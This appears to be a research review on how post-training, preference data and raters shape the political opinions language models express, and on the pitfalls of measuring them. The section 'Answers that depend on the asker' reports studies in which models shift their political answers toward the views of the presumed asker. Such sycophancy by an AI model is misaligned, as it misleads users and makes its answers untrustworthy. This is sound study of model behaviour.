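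The last experiment used prompts for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance on the proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, most multiple-choice prompts produced agreement while most free-text prompts produced disagreement. No proposition showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the format itself favours agreement or disagreement, whatever the subject. The changes can still look political, because the test assigns a political meaning to every "agree". About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions were from left to right.

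These models date from 2023, and Röttger and colleagues thought more thorough post-training might make later ones steadier. Even these two models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten phrasings, and some of their answers never changed. The researchers place them somewhere between a single stable persona and a wide range of possible characters, and recommend limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting in which it was tested.

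### Answers that depend on the asker

Newer models change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 Pew survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. As in OpinionQA, a benchmark built from Pew surveys, they checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. With no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

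Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed the models' answers little, which suggests that the models may already treat survey questions as coming from a researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models state which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models named the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard test partly measures how models adjust their answers to suit an imagined academic. They caution that a model's report about the asker may not describe the computation behind its answer.

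The result is evidence against the idea that a model has a fixed position it would state to anyone. However, all six models leaned left on three different questionnaires when the asker was unidentified, so their default answers were consistent. A model that reliably gives one answer to conservatives and another to everyone else has a stable pattern of answers, though not a single position. Training could change the default answers, how much the model adjusts them to the asker, or both. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 yield more often to a user's objection. A training stage with that effect could change a questionnaire score just by making the model adjust its answers more to the person it presumes is asking.

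### Base models that do not answer

Measuring what post-training changed requires a score for the base model, but a base model may not answer the question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found that "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens after a yes-or-no question. They therefore put 60 other questions in the prompt, with the answers one Swiss politician had given to a voting-advice website, and had the model predict the same politician's answer to one more question. They repeated this for 192 members of parliament and seven statements about values. They defined a model's bias on a statement as its average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who had said yes.

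The base version of OLMo 7B, an early member of the Olmo family, predicted "no" for all 1,222 usable pairs of politician and statement. The instruct version, which had post-training, predicted "no" for 1,156 of them. Taken at face value, the base model's answers opposed the free market, redistribution, environmental protection and tough punishment all at once. On the bias measure, a model that always answers "no" appears most opposed to whichever statement the politicians liked best. With fewer examples in the prompt, the base model no longer answered "no" every time, so even this pattern depended on the prompt.

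OLMo's base model also had the most consistent bias score in the study. Over 50 paraphrases of each statement, the score's standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the instruct version. A model can be consistent across wordings because its answers don't depend on the question.

The method worked better with Llama 3.1 70B. On the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays at home full-time, the base model overestimated the politicians' agreement by 21 points, and the instruct model underestimated it by 26.5. On the benefits of digitalization, the base model's estimate was 23.5 points too low, and the instruct model's was 0.9 too high. These shifts run in opposite directions, so a general drift toward "no" cannot explain both. They still may not be changes of opinion, because the task is to predict someone else's answer, and post-training raised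 the model's accuracy at this from 54.5% to 83.9%. Another approach avoids questions and compares the perplexity of partisan texts under the base model.

### More neutral answers after post-training

Post-training can also make a model take sides less often. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. They used five differently worded multiple-choice prompts to ask models whether they supported each post, opposed it, were neutral or were not sure. The researchers compared three base models with their instruct versions. The agreement columns show how consistent the answers to the five prompts were, first counting all answers and then leaving out "neutral" and "not sure".

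| Model | Version | Neutral answers | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, sides only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 3.1% | 60.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruct | 22.1% | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 11.4% | 61.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 5.1% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruct | 16.2% | 54.2% | 70.3% |

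Gemma appears to become much less consistent after post-training, but the drop disappears if we count only the answers that take a side. The instruct model's answers mostly switched between taking a side and staying neutral, rather than between support and opposition. Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the model to be neutral, though they cannot test this with their comparison.

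A rise in neutral answers can look like a shift from one side to the other. Suppose a base model's answers to the immigration question are 55% supporting, 3% neutral and 42% opposing, and post-training raises the neutral share to 22%. The extra neutral answers could replace supporting and opposing answers in proportion to their original shares, or replace only supporting answers.

| Model | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Support among answers that take a side |
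|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 3% | 42% | 57% |
| Instruct, both sides replaced | 44% | 22% | 34% | 57% |
| Instruct, only support replaced | 36% | 22% | 42% | 46% |

In the first case support falls by 11 points, which looks like a move against immigration if a study reports support alone, but the balance between support and opposition is unchanged once neutral answers are left out. In the second case opposing answers come to outnumber supporting ones, with or without the neutral answers, although no answer has switched from support to opposition. The stance distribution has changed, and users will now see more arguments against immigration than for it. But the model has learned to withhold supporting answers, which is different from learning to argue the other side. To distinguish the two, researchers have to compare both models' answers to each prompt and count how many switched from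 support to opposition.

The Political Compass Test cannot make this distinction because it has no neutral option. When an answer has become neutral, researchers either leave it out of the score or use a forceful prompt to make the model pick a side. Refusals cause a similar problem when researchers rank the values a model favours.

### Why released pairs cannot isolate the data

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) compared base and instruct models from several developers and found that they differed in different directions. The paper tested conflicts between a local custom and a personal preference. In one scenario, a guest in India would rather eat while the food is hot, but custom is to wait for the host. The model chooses between following the custom and allowing the preference. Llama's instruct version allowed the preference much more often than its base version, and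 Qwen's slightly more often. DeepSeek's and Mistral's instruct versions followed the custom more often than their base versions, with Mistral's shifting furthest.

Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model cards, the documents developers publish with their models. Llama's card describes SFT and human feedback aimed at helpfulness and safety, while Mistral's mentions little beyond instruction fine-tuning. Training for helpfulness might teach a model to respect personal wishes. The researchers call this evidence correlational, because the cards do not disclose the full training data or what the developers rewarded.

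Even with full disclosure, comparing a base model with its instruct version would not isolate the effect of the post-training data, because the developer may change the demonstrations, the comparisons, the algorithm, the number of stages and the layout of the prompt between the two. Llama and Mistral also differ in pretraining, so the same post-training data could have changed their opinions differently. A released pair can show the combined effect of one developer's choices if the test works on both models. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers need at least two training runs that start from the same model and use the same method with different data.

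### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that an average over many prompts can be stable even when single answers are not. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format, option order and other features. For a score *C* and a prompt configuration *s*, they split the variance into two parts:

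Var(*C*) = E<sub>*s*</sub>[ Var(*C* | *s*) ] + Var<sub>*s*</sub>( E[*C* | *s*] ).

The first part is the spread of a model's answers to a fixed prompt. The second is the variation between prompts, which the researchers divided further among wording, language and the other features. Sampling more answers to one prompt gives a more precise average for that prompt, but addressing the variation between prompts requires a range of prompts.

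Changing the wording, language or answer format shifted the models' scores, as did asking a model to write out its reasons before choosing. Most of the models still leaned toward the libertarian left on average, but the researchers chose the mix of prompts, and a different mix could give a different average.

Debevc and colleagues also show that a model can score near the centre without being centrist. They reconstructed the test's scoring rule from 372 random sets of answers. When they average over different orders and labels of the options, a model that guesses or always picks the first option scores at the centre. This may be why the smallest models scored near it. In a single test, random answers produce an economic score with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so one score of −2 is weak evidence of a leaning. If training moves a small model from 0 to −4, the model may have learned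 to respond to the propositions rather than changed an opinion it already had.

The averages would be more convincing if other tests gave the same result. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by arguing that models lean the same way on different questionnaires, but concedes that a fixed choice cannot capture open-ended reasoning. The agreement between questionnaires is weaker evidence if they share a format and suggest that the same kind of person is asking.

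Examples in the prompt can also reduce the effect of wording. Haller and colleagues included a politician's answers in the prompt for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which cut the standard deviation across paraphrases from 25.7 points to 14.5. Random answers cut it to 17.4, so most of the reduction came from showing the model what an answer should look like.

Free text avoids the fixed options but needs a reliable classifier to label the answers. Röttger and colleagues' classifier matched human labels on at least 99% of answers. Osman and colleagues' classifier was right on 31 of 35 replies to politicians' posts and 28 of 35 comments accompanying a shared post. Osman and colleagues also compared free text with multiple choice for Gemma. In 1,460 cases, at least four of the five multiple-choice prompts gave the same answer, but both kinds of free text matched that answer in only 49% of those cases.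 Two annotators then read 30 cases of disagreement, with three judgements in each. Of the 90 judgements, 22 involved weak or hedged stances and 10 involved answers that missed the post's main claim. Many apparent contradictions may therefore come from hedging or misreading, although 30 cases are too few to estimate how many.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of training from that of text-generation settings. They gave the test to four open models under ten phrasings, while varying the temperature, the number of likely tokens to sample from, and the number of candidate texts kept during generation (the beams). The first two settings had no significant effect, and the number of beams mattered only for some models. Phrasing had a clearer effect, especially on economic scores.

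The researchers then fine-tuned each model separately on eight datasets and collected 2,693 test results, including those from the original models. After accounting for phrasing, they still found that fine-tuning changed the scores, except for Falcon's economic score. For Gemma and Mistral, the size of the change also depended on the phrasing, so testing with a single prompt could overstate or understate it.

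This answers the objection that differences after training are only sampling noise, but non-political data changed the scores about as often as political data did. Four of the datasets were political, such as news articles and American voters' conversations with language models about politics, and four were not, such as film reviews and mathematics. Across the four models, the non-political datasets significantly changed 26 of 32 scores and the political ones 24 of 32. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, while summaries of political news moved it by 2.4. A changed score therefore does not show that the model learned a position from the political content of its training data. These counts ignore the size of the changes, though. For Gemma, the news articles moved the social score by 2.0 points and the film reviews by only 0.4.

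### What a claim about training has to show

Suppose researchers train two copies of a model on different comparisons and report that one now supports immigration more. The evidence should meet these conditions:

- **Balanced wording.** Both copies answer the same paraphrases, and "yes" favours immigration in half of them and opposes it in the other half. A model that always says no then contradicts itself instead of looking like an opponent of immigration.
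- **A difference larger than the noise.** Researchers sample several answers to each of many wordings and compare the copies wording by wording. The difference should hold across most wordings, not just in the total.
- **Free text as well as fixed choices.** People check the classifier on answers from both copies, because one copy may hedge more and be harder to classify.
- **Separate counts.** The report gives the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing answers, separates refusals from balanced discussion, and counts how many prompts switched sides.
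- **Different askers.** The difference appears when the prompt gives no information about the user, and the researchers also report the results for users from each side.
- **A non-political control.** A third copy receives the same amount of training on unrelated material, and the researchers repeat every run with new random seeds. Only a shift beyond the control's can count as an effect of the political content.
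- **One change at a time.** The copies share a starting model and a training method. The strictest version also keeps the texts identical and swaps only the chosen and rejected labels, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

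## The view that preference data decide

If training data determine a model's opinions, whoever chooses the data also chooses the opinions. A developer who marks answers that support immigration as preferred would get a model that supports it, and reversing the labels would produce a model that opposes it. This view gained support in 2023, when researchers compared companies' models with opinion surveys and found that some models trained on human feedback resembled a different part of the American public than base models did. Later experiments trained copies of one model toward opposite positions to test whether their answers would match the data.

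### OpinionQA and the shift after human feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA test from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew surveys. Pew records each respondent's party, age, income, religion and other traits, so the researchers could calculate how often each of 60 groups of Americans chose each answer. For a model, they took the probability it assigned to each answer letter as the next token, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one.

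They then measured how far apart the two distributions were. They numbered the options in order and used the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the smallest average number of steps that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For distributions *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> over a set of questions *Q*, each with *N* options, the alignment score is

*A*(*D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub>; *Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ<sub>*q*∈*Q*</sub> [ 1 − WD(*D*<sub>1</sub>(*q*), *D*<sub>2</sub>(*q*)) / (*N* − 1) ].

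Suppose a survey asks whether the country should admit many more, somewhat more, somewhat fewer or many fewer immigrants, and everyone in a group answers "many more". A model that always answers "somewhat more" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always answers "many fewer" is three steps away and scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the options would put both models equally far from the group.

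The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models with further training were closest to liberals and to well-educated people with high incomes. They also matched the overall population less well than the base models did, and text-davinci-003, the newest of them, scored worse than the base model davinci. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall population than any of the models was. The liberal lean did not extend to religion, where text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both matched conservatives.

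On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. It gave over 99% to approval of Joe Biden, though real groups of voters rarely agree that much. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the model had learned only the most common answers of certain groups. They sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all the probability was on its most common answer, and found that the model's answers on contentious topics matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most likely answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though it did not reproduce the disagreement among them.

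Either preference optimization with a small β or demonstrations that all take the same side would produce such an exaggerated majority, so we can't tell from the score for Biden which kind of data was responsible.

Newer models still lean left, including the six that Törnberg and Schimmel tested. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of prominent models, also describes consistent political behaviour and a shifted baseline that makes the models appear more neutral than they are.

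### Why companies' models could not show which data mattered

The models davinci and text-davinci-003 differ in more than the feedback used to train them. According to the model descriptions that Santurkar and colleagues collected, text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002, a different model from davinci, and learned from demonstrations written by people. OpenAI described text-davinci-003 only as an improved version of text-davinci-002. The shift in opinion could therefore have come from the different starting model or the demonstrations, before any preference optimization.

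AI21's instruction-tuned model, however, still gave answers similar to those of the base models. This suggests that training a model to follow instructions does not automatically make it more liberal, and it fits the view that the content of the data matters. But AI21 and OpenAI also started from different models. Santurkar and colleagues add that one of AI21's supposed base models, j1-grande, may itself have had instruction training, which would make the similarity less informative.

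OpenAI has not published the datasets behind its production models or details of the people who labelled the data. Without the datasets, outside researchers could not retrain the models with the political examples removed or their labels reversed, so they needed models whose training they controlled.

### Training one model in opposite directions

Researchers have since trained openly available models on deliberately partisan data. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used both demonstrations and comparisons. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) used only demonstrations, while *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) used only comparisons. The table gives the starting models and the amount of data.

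| Study | Starting models | Training | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agiza and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Demonstrations | 11,000 left, 9,000 right |
| Agiza and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Comparisons (DPO) | 2,300 left, 2,800 right |
| Paschalides and colleagues | Base versions of Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B | Demonstrations | 2,093 to 6,843 question-and-answer pairs per position, plus other tasks |
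| Weeber and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B | Comparisons (DPO) | 20,000 for each side |

All three studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains small added matrices, leaves the original parameters unchanged, and takes little compute. Agiza and colleagues needed only one graphics card.

For PoliTune, Agiza and colleagues collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and left-leaning posts from Democratic forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama3-70B, discarded posts that were irrelevant or did not fit the intended ideology. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction that the post could answer. In the demonstration datasets, the post itself served as the response. For the comparisons, Llama3-70B wrote two new responses to the instruction, one that expressed the ideology and one that opposed it.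 In one right-leaning pair, the chosen response says Biden's policies harmed millions of Americans, and the rejected one says they improved millions of lives.

During training, the researchers repeatedly asked the models for their views on subjects such as the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). After training on right-leaning demonstrations, Llama3-8B's scores came close to 20. Training on comparisons also moved the model in the intended direction, left or right, and the Political Compass Test showed the intended shift in both cases. The paper's charts of these results include the average score over all prompts but no measure of variation between training runs.

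The test had only five prompts, two of them identical, and all five asked openly about politics. A model could learn to praise or condemn a few politicians without changing its answers on housing or wages. The written examples also show that a fixed-choice questionnaire can mislead, because it records only whether the model agrees, not its reasons. After training on comparisons, a Llama model strongly agreed that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, a priority usually associated with the right, but it argued that lower inflation would help people left behind by stagnant wages and make the economy more equitable.

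The study does not settle whether comparisons work better than demonstrations, because the comparison datasets were smaller and contained responses that Llama3-70B had written in full, orderly prose, while the demonstrations were social media posts. The models also copied these styles. When asked about the death penalty, the model trained on posts gave a short sentence in lower case, while the one trained on comparisons gave a structured argument about racial disparities and wrongful convictions. Raw posts without instructions shifted the models less effectively, so both the format and the political content of the data affected the result.

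**Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT.** In 2024, David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 conversational models. He also included two deliberately partisan models, which he describes as conversational models further fine-tuned on politically biased data. They show that further training can still move an assistant toward a chosen part of the political spectrum. His description does not mention comparisons, so these models are evidence for the influence of training data in general more than for that of preference data.

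**Five positions instead of two.** Paschalides and colleagues asked whether training could separate neighbouring positions, such as banning fossil fuels immediately and replacing them over a decade. They collected statements by 447 American politicians and placed the politicians on a scale according to whose bills they had co-sponsored. To build the scale, they counted how often each member of Congress supported every other member's bills, put the counts in a matrix, and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns. The second pattern separated progressives from conservatives. A clustering algorithm then divided the politicians into five groups, from the progressive left to the conservative right.

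GPT-4o rewrote the politicians' statements in the first person and added matching neutral questions. The researchers trained each model first on broadly left, centre or right material, and then on the answers of one of the five groups. They also trained it to complete party manifestos, analyse bills and rank statements by how well each fitted its assigned position. In the final tests, they compared the models' rankings of new statements, gave the models several political questionnaires, and asked them whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills.

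Training made the models markedly better at representing and distinguishing the five positions. Naming the desired position in the prompt as well improved the results only slightly. Similarly, when Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer released models through prompts, most models moved somewhat closer to the target group, but the differences between groups remained.

These models provide limited evidence about ordinary assistants, because each was trained with instructions saying that it had a "strong and unwavering political ideology" and must answer accordingly. A model may have learned which views to express under such an instruction, and might still give a balanced answer to a user who asks about immigration without one.

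### Why movement to the right was larger

Weeber and colleagues provide the most closely matched comparison of left and right training. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos. In the left-leaning dataset, the preferred answers agreed with the left statements and disagreed with the right ones, and in the right-leaning dataset this was reversed. Each statement appeared twice, once with each order of the answer options. Since agreement was the preferred answer in half of the examples, a model could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

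For the test, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which recommend parties based on a voter's views. They varied the wording of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version. Before any partisan training, they tested 15 instruction-tuned models this way and kept the six that passed at least half of the consistency checks. All six mostly leaned left. They then picked Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B for the experiment.

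After training, both models moved in the intended direction on most of eight policy issues, including environmental protection, the welfare state and migration. The movement to the right was much larger, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models' left-leaning starting point. Such a starting point can produce this difference even when both datasets change the odds of an answer by the same factor. Suppose a model supports immigration in 80% of its answers and opposes it in the rest, so the odds of support are 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises support to 97%, a gain of 17 points. Dividing them by 7.4 lowers support to 35%, a loss of 45 points. A larger change in percentage points therefore doesn't mean that models learn conservative opinions more easily.

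The same asymmetry appears without any training. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one, and that models further to the left by default moved further right. Adaptation to the asker may not be the only reason, since these models had more room to move right.

Weeber and colleagues made another pair of datasets by sorting statements on a general left-right scale for manifestos, rather than by whether each category favoured or opposed the eight policy issues. These datasets also shifted the models, but by less, so general left- or right-wing material was apparently less effective than material on the issues in the test.

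Although the partisan data were entirely in English, the models' answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian shifted along with their English answers. After training, Phi3.5-3B showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama3.1-8B showed only one, on the welfare state, after training toward right-wing views. A developer who changes a model's opinions for English-speaking users may therefore also change them for others. The experiment covers only widely used Western European languages. It does not show how the transfer happens, but the models may process these languages through shared, largely English-based concepts.

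Weeber and colleagues also asked the models to write opinionated summaries on topics such as privatization and public ownership, and had another language model classify each summary's position. Left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning summaries and right-trained models the least, so part of the change carried over to free text. But nearly all the models, including the right-trained ones, still leaned left. The partisan comparisons used the same question templates as the main test, and a model may learn to choose the conservative option in that format without adopting conservative arguments elsewhere.

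### Party models that argue in negotiations

Some researchers now use partisan training as a tool. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, trained versions of Gemma-3 27B to represent Flemish parties in simulated coalition talks after the 2019 election. Gemma wrote at least one question a citizen might ask about each passage of a party's manifesto, along with a chosen answer in the party's voice and a rejected answer that argued from an opposing ideology or took no side. The researchers first trained on the chosen answers as demonstrations for five passes, then on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers for three, with β = 0.1.

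They included comparisons because they expected that a model trained on demonstrations alone would keep its habit of neutrality and return to balanced answers under hostile questioning. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations makes all other answers less likely as a group, while a comparison in which the neutral answer is the rejected one specifically makes neutral answers less likely.

In preliminary tests, Van Mulders and colleagues found that a mediator without party training favoured moderate parties, even when told how much voting power each party had. A mediator trained on the largest party's data accounted for those differences better. This suggests that the partisan data changed how the model handled a negotiation as well as what it said about policy. In all three full simulations, the largest party, N-VA, had the most influence on the final agreement. This result is weak evidence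 of training's effect, because the mediator was itself an N-VA model and every party model could look up passages from its party's manifesto during the talks.

### From partisan datasets to ordinary ones

These experiments show that a few thousand examples can change a model's stated opinions, and that the direction of the change depends on the data. Kamal and colleagues found that training on film reviews or mathematics can also change a model's score on the Political Compass Test. But if left-leaning and right-leaning copies of the same model move apart under matched training, a general effect of further training cannot explain the difference. Weeber and colleagues provide good evidence of this kind by reversing the preferences. The evidence from PoliTune is weaker because its two sets of posts came from different websites and could differ in more than their politics.

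The effect of partisan preference data does not show that ordinary preference data gave commercial models their opinions. Every pair in a partisan dataset can set one position against another and favour the same side, whereas an ordinary dataset consists largely of requests for code, explanations and advice. Even when the subject is political, both responses may take the same position, and raters may choose the clearer or more accurate one. Bhatia and colleagues found little difference between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected responses in widely used preference datasets. Real datasets also mix the choices of people who disagree with each other.

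Supporters of the view can reply that a small imbalance may be enough, even if no one chose the data for their politics. Suppose raters choose a supporting answer over an opposing one in 55% of comparisons, perhaps because the supporting answers are better written. At the theoretical optimum for β = 0.1, a model that started from an even split would give supporting answers 88% of the time.

The small size of the partisan datasets also supports this view. PoliTune's 2,300 left-leaning preference pairs would make up less than 1% of the 260,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 recipe, and an ordinary dataset could contain that many political pairs without its developers noticing. But PoliTune used only partisan pairs for DPO. In an ordinary run, the political pairs would be scattered among hundreds of thousands of others, and their effects would partly cancel out if some favoured the left and others the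 right.

Because a model's opinions are so easy to shift, it is unclear whether preference data supply those opinions or only select them. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and argues that alignment training is shallow and leaves the partisan structure inside the model intact. If so, 2,300 comparisons may be enough to shift a model because it can already answer as a progressive or a conservative would, and training only has to make one kind of answer more likely. Whoever chooses the data would still determine which side users hear, but only among positions the model had already learned.

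To test this directly, researchers could find the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset whose responses take different political positions. They could then train one copy of a model on the full dataset, another with those pairs removed, and a third with the labels on those pairs reversed. If the three copies gave similar answers about immigration, the political content of the comparisons could not explain much of the model's opinion. If they gave different answers, the experiment would show that ordinary comparisons can change a model's opinions, as deliberately partisan datasets do.

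## The view that raters and rule-writers decide

A model's opinions may come from the people who judged the responses in its preference data, or from those who wrote the rules for judging them. On this view, an assistant supports immigration because its raters preferred answers that support it, or because such answers did better under the rules. If so, when two groups label the same responses, the models trained on their labels will differ in the same ways the groups do. Changing the rules should also change the model's opinions, even if the prompts and responses stay the same.

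### Who the raters are

Researchers can test this only if they know who made each choice, which older datasets rarely record. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic's HH-RLHF with two newer datasets, PRISM and their own Community Alignment, collected at Meta.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
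| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Separates the choices of different raters | No | Yes | Yes |

The 115 raters of HH-RLHF made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so a few people with unusual views could have affected many labels. The published data pool the raters' choices, so nobody can use them to check whether this happened.

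*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a project meant to record disagreement. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and the British and American participants included census-representative samples. The organizers asked for conversations on any subject, on the participant's values, or on a controversial topic. Participants scored the responses from 1 to 100, so the data show how strongly they preferred one answer to another.

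For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Each rater saw four responses to a prompt and picked the best. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this leaves the order of the other three unknown. But at least ten people rated the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how raters' opinions differ on a single question. In HH-RLHF and PRISM, each prompt had only one rater.

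### What the labels favour

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what raters favour without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of responses, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference with a few features out of a set of 32. They used GPT-5 to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

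The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions that have correct answers, such as math problems. One dataset comes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and another comes from Reddit.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% |
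| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34% |

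The labels conflict most clearly on refusals. LMArena's users voted against them, often in favour of toxic text, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred a model that deflected unethical requests. Developers often mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

PRISM's labels are the most relevant to political opinions. If these patterns carry over to the immigration question, raters would tend to prefer a neutral answer that presents several viewpoints to a plain "yes", and would rate a refusal to discuss the subject lower still. A model trained on these labels might therefore give more balanced answers, whether its raters were for or against immigration. The Reddit labels would favour a definite answer, but not a particular side. Raters can thus affect how readily a model takes a position without affecting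 which position it takes.

These contrasts do not prove that the raters hold different values, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, their responses and the raters' reasons for taking part. Someone who asks for help on LMArena wants an answer and may find a refusal annoying, whereas a paid rater may be following instructions about harmful content. Movva and colleagues also stress that their features correlate with the raters' choices but may not have caused them.

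The sustainability result shows that inferring raters' opinions from their labels can be misleading. About 75% of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmental protection is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A person who asks for a cheap hotel may reject an answer about eco-lodges and still worry about the climate. But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to give lower scores to any mention of the environment, including in answers about energy policy. The assistant might then take a position that most of its raters would reject.

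Changing the labels changes what a reward model learns. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied. A reward model trained on the original data preferred the safe response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. After 1,000 swaps, the score was 46.2%, with no loss on the other parts of the test. The prompts and responses were the same in both runs, so whoever decides which response is better has real influence over the reward model. The test did not measure political positions.

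### When the reward model disagrees with its raters

A reward model does not reproduce every judgement in its training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open project. One was trained on three datasets about general text quality, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo check each dialogue in HH-RLHF for 19 features. They called helpfulness and harmlessness target features, because the dataset is supposed to teach them. They called the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, spoiler features, because a model may learn them by accident.

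They then estimated how much each feature added to a dialogue's reward when the others stayed the same. In the model without HH-RLHF, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. In the model with HH-RLHF, it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Most of this supports the view that raters decide, since the model learned to reward what the raters had been asked to judge and relied less on eloquence.

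Even so, in 26% of the pairs, the model trained on HH-RLHF gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected, compared with 43% for the model trained without it. In 8% of all pairs, only the model trained without HH-RLHF agreed with the human label.

Poor labels may be part of the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo, using only its own judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous entries cause many of the mismatches. They also suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. If so, what the reward model learned from other text sometimes overrides the raters' judgement. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone also led to more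 mismatches.

### Where raters disagree

Who the raters are matters only if different raters would have chosen differently. Using the Community Alignment data, Movva and colleagues estimated how much the effect of each feature varied from one rater to another. The effect of layout varied the most, almost twice as much as that of any other feature. Most raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

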